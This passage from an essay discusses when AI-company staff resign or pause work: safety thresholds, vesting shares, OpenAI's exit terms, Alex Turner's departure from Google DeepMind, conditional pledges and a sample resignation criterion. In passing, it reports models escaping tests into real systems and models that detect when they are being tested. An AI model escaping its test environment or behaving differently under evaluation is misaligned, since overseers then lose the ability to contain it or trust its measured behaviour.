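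Thresholds have a better record of producing safeguards than pauses. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities because its framework required protection at that level. Without the framework, OpenAI might have advertised the results as an impressive score.

Incidents are a poor substitute for thresholds, because something has to go wrong first. They also don't always lead to a pause. In August, after OpenAI announced its two-week stop, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet that summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of tests and into real systems. 北京商报 reports that the company responded by moving about 150 engineers to security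 and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

A developer could write down in advance how it will respond to an incident, as well as to a model becoming more capable. OpenAI already has a small rule like this. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so doubt is enough reason to stop. Neither company has published anything as definite about when a whole training run should end.

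## When individuals decide to leave

An employee of an AI company can set their own stopping point without waiting for the company to set one. They can resign without anybody's agreement, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos. Several researchers left the leading AI companies in 2026 because they thought the work had gone wrong, but few seem to have decided beforehand what would make them leave.

### Why people stay longer than they meant to

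Money is the obvious obstacle to leaving. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees own them only after working there for a set time. Suppose an engineer has $50,000 of shares vesting every three months. Whenever something at work troubles them, the next $50,000 is at most three months away, so it seems sensible to wait for it. Waiting will seem just as sensible after each payment. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for staff has pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

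Shares also give employees a reason to oppose a pause, since a company that stops developing its models will probably be worth less. A commenter on the forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggested paying employees mainly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped.

Some people who leave risk their right to stay in the country as well as their pay. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out that staff in the United States on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs.

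The loss of friendships and identity is harder to measure in money. People who have spent years at a company often have most of their friends there, and may see themselves as among the careful people who keep it honest. If they resign, they have to give up that view of themselves or admit it was wrong.

People also stay because they believe a replacement would be worse. They may well be right, but that's a reason to stay only if they would do the job differently. A scrupulous engineer who makes a targeting system run faster does the same harm as a less scrupulous one would. Someone who chooses which safety tests to run has a much better case for staying.

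### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked people leaving to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, Vox revealed. The agreement barred them from disclosing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

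Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision that allowed this. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them.

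The terms could do harm even if OpenAI never enforced them. Someone who thought a project had gone too far could leave quietly to keep the money, and their former colleagues would never learn why. Withdrawing the terms removed the threat of losing that money, but staff still owe the company confidentiality. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Curi. Anyone who plans to explain their resignation should therefore read their contract well before they resign.

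### Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind

Turner's departure is unusually well documented because Turner published a long account of it. On 1 January 2026, Turner recorded a forecast of how likely he or she was to leave DeepMind that year. Later that month, federal agents shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and started looking for ways to get Google to stop. The campaign grew when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use".

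Over the next few months Turner argued against such a deal on DeepMind's internal channels and collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also recruited Dean and several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and used holiday time to write the framework for government contracts. Hassabis passed the framework to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Managers said there was no need to worry because Google's leaders wouldn't agree to such a deal, and Turner wrote a memo explaining why they probably would.

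Google signed on 27 April, and Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. After that, Turner wrote, "I just couldn't do any more work." Turner left on 9 June with no job to go to.

Turner's January forecast wasn't a tripwire, because it covered leaving for any reason and a forecast isn't a commitment. Turner also made it before the shootings and before the Pentagon's demand of 9 January, so it almost certainly wasn't about the contract.

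By February Turner had concluded that Google would probably sign the contract and had begun to think about leaving. By April Turner had also written 25 pages on which contracts Google should refuse, but Turner's account doesn't mention any earlier promise to resign. Turner thinks that without the deal, the departure would probably have come a few months later, so the contract may have affected the timing more than the decision to leave.

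Still, the months of campaigning committed Turner somewhat, as a written promise would have. Turner had told hundreds of colleagues what was wrong with a deal like this, so it would have been hard to decide in May that it was tolerable after all. Most people can't count on finding themselves unable to work when a project crosses a line. Feynman, for example, had no trouble continuing to work on the atomic bomb when Germany surrendered.

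More than 600 employees, including Turner, signed the letter against classified work. But the only other person Turner knew to have left over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, Google's phone software. Some signers may have left quietly, and signing didn't commit anyone to resigning. Still, a company that receives such a letter can reasonably expect nearly all the signers to stay.

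### The people who had signed a pledge

Turner did have a clear condition in mind for Dean. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to leave if Google signed a contract without limits on them. They had lunch in March. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to resign, and had found several senior colleagues willing to back him.

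Google signed anyway, and Dean stayed. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least one binding limit. This is possible, but Google's chief executive might instead have heard the threat and decided that the Pentagon was more dangerous.

Hassabis and Shane Legg had also signed the pledge, and they stayed too. Turner thinks people in their position can honestly explain how staying fits the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or quit. To Turner, staying looks like support for autonomous weapons, because they are helping to build the best model they can for an army that wants such weapons, and their company has given up its right to refuse that use.

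A signer could reply that a general-purpose model supports a weapon no more than an operating system does. The pledge's wording doesn't settle this. It also doesn't mention resigning, so a signer could think it was enough to avoid weapons work. But Turner's request for an explanation seems fair, because the signers had gained some credit for promising publicly, and explaining themselves would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up their jobs.

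Dean left Google in early August, a little over three months after the deal. According to the design company ZURB, he and three colleagues started Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in science and engineering. ZURB attributes the split to a disagreement over research and products. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind the same day Dean left, but became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to TBPN's *What Just Happened at Google DeepMind?*

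Turner praised Dean for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connected his departure with the contract. The praise is generous, because Dean had an ordinary reason to leave, which was to start a company with people he had worked with for years. If the contract was also a reason, his silence about it spared the remaining signers an awkward question.

### Coxon, Robinson and Sharma

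Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. In a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

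Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, and about models that were getting harder to monitor and could often detect when someone was testing them.

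David Robinson led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) says he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

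Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February with a two-page letter saying the world was in peril from several crises at once. He planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the company.

As far as the public record shows, none of the three named a criterion beforehand, though they may have had private ones. Their stated reasons are mostly about pressure and culture, which build up gradually, so it's difficult to say why any of them left when they did rather than six months earlier or later. Coxon came closest to giving a criterion that someone could have written down in advance, because researchers can measure how often a model recognises a test.

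They may still have been right to leave. A criterion covers only what its author thought of, and an experienced person can often tell that something is wrong before they can define it. Robinson could have seen every launch follow the written rules and still been right that the company was careless. But a company can easily dismiss a general judgement. OpenAI answered Robinson by listing the improvements it was making to its security and testing, and nobody could point to a particular promise it had broken.

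Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI the same week that Sharma resigned, gave a more definite reason for leaving: ChatGPT had started to show advertisements. OpenAI promised that the advertisements wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig expected the money from them to give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Someone with that worry could have decided, long before any advertisement appeared, to treat the first one as a tripwire.

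### Stopping only if others stop

A researcher who stops work alone usually achieves little and may lose a lot. A *conditional pledge* is meant to solve this by having people promise to stop only if enough others do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for staff at seven AI companies, including two in China. If at least *N* employees at each company sign, all signers stop making AI more capable for at least *K* months. They could take leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety work.

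A website would check that signers worked at the companies and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. Signing would therefore carry very little risk at first, provided the website kept the names secret. The proposal states that it has no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

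The hard part is choosing *N*. A letter from July 2026 gives a rough idea of the numbers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI research. It didn't commit them to stopping anything. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes a count of signatures at three companies. Suppose a quarter of those people would also sign a conditional pledge:

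| Company | Signed the letter | Share of staff | Would sign the pledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 136 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 87 |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 49 |

If *N* is 100, only Anthropic has enough signers, so nobody stops. If *N* is 40, all three companies have enough and 272 people stop, which is about 1% of their combined staff. The outcome depends on whether the company with the fewest signers reaches *N*. A pledge that also needed 40 people at xAI would probably fail, because hardly anyone there seems to have signed the letter.

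One percent could matter more than it sounds if it included the people who design the largest training runs. But a company would also pay the most to keep those people, which is Turner's objection to large coalitions. If several senior people threaten to leave together, the chief executive can offer just a few of them $15 million each to stay. If some accept, the rest stop believing that their departure will change anything, so they stay too.

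Suppose 12 senior researchers sign a pledge that takes effect if at least 10 of them hold to it. The company can stop it from taking effect by winning over three of them, which would cost $45 million at $15 million each. In general, with *S* signers and a threshold of *N*, the company has to win over *S* − *N* + 1. If the threshold were six, it would have to win over seven, at a cost of $105 million, but the threat of losing six people would also put less pressure on it.

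Keeping the signers' names secret helps because the company doesn't know whom to pay, although it could make offers to everyone it especially wants to keep. Secrecy also makes it harder for signers to judge how committed the others are. The pledge could instead bind everyone permanently once it takes effect, even if one person withdraws, but nothing could force them to keep it.

Turner's solution was to rely on Dean alone, which left no coalition for anyone to split. Its weakness was that it depended entirely on whether Dean would act.

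### Influence from inside

The best argument for staying is that staff sometimes get the company to change. Researchers at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, according to Curi. OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois on transparency and another in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. The researchers may be claiming too much credit, since the political mood had also changed and a spokesperson said the company's policies depended on what it was seeing in its own technology.

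Turner's campaign is also evidence for staying, at least for a while. Only an employee could have organised that petition or got the framework to Hassabis. Some Pentagon officials became warier of Google partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic, and their wariness may have delayed the deal.

If the people most worried about safety leave, colleagues who worry less will make the next decision. In May 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling future superhuman systems. Fortune (2024) described their exits as part of a run of departures from safety, policy and governance, and OpenAI soon broke up the team. Their leaving may have made the company less careful, though they presumably left because they already thought it wasn't careful enough.

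Turner answers the argument for staying at Google to influence it by asking, "What steering?" The Pentagon contract was about as clear a test as Google will ever face, and the people who had stayed for that reason didn't get a single binding limit into it. Turner argues that if they still stay, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they won't act and will trust their next promise less.

This argument is persuasive about people who have made a public promise, but less so about everyone else, because failing to stop one contract doesn't show that they will fail to stop the next. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest suggests that somebody there still had some influence.

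People who stay can also speak out. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He kept his job. An outsider might reasonably take his statements more seriously because he had a reason to defend the company.

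But researchers have influence largely because they can leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best scientists. That is true only while some scientists would leave, so a researcher who has privately decided never to resign is relying on the credibility of others who might.

Whether to stay or leave depends a lot on the job. Someone who helps decide what a company releases, and can name a decision they changed, has a good reason to stay. Someone whose work mainly makes the model more capable, and who hopes to have influence later, should be more suspicious of that hope. They could write down which decision they expect to affect and by when, then check whether they did.

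### A worked personal criterion

Suppose an engineer joins an AI company to make its model more reliable for ordinary users, and worries about weapons. In the first month they might write:

> I will resign if the company lets any customer use our model to choose whom to attack without a person deciding on each target. I will treat a signed contract or a change to the published rules as proof. If the press reports such a contract and the company won't show staff the relevant clause within thirty days, I will assume the report is right. I will hand in my notice within thirty days of having that proof or making that assumption, even if shares are about to vest. I will reread this page every 1 March and 1 September. My sister, who doesn't work in AI or depend on my salary, has a copy, and she will decide if we disagree about whether the condition has been met. I will keep nine months of living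 costs in cash.

Google's contract would have met this condition. Journalists reported on 28 April 2026 that Google had given up any veto over lawful uses. If Google hadn't shown staff the clause by 28 May, the engineer would have had until 27 June to give notice. Turner left a few weeks before that deadline, so the timetable isn't too strict to be realistic.

The thirty days before notice give the engineer time to object internally and find out whether the report was wrong. The fixed deadline matters because there will always be another payment of shares to wait for. The two dates for rereading are there because most of the drift may happen in years without dramatic news. To loosen the condition on either date, the engineer should have to persuade their sister that they have learned something.

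A witness has to be willing to be annoying. A colleague would understand the contract better than the sister does, but would have shares too and might hope the engineer stays. The engineer also can't show the sister confidential documents, so the evidence consists of published rules, press reports and whether the company answers a question.

The savings take the longest to arrange. An engineer who spends $5,000 a month needs $45,000 to cover nine months, and saving that at $2,500 a month would take a year and a half. Until then they might not be able to afford to act on the rest of the page, so they should start saving the month they write it. An engineer on a work visa should also find out in advance who else could sponsor them, because nine months of savings won't help much if they have to leave the country after two months.
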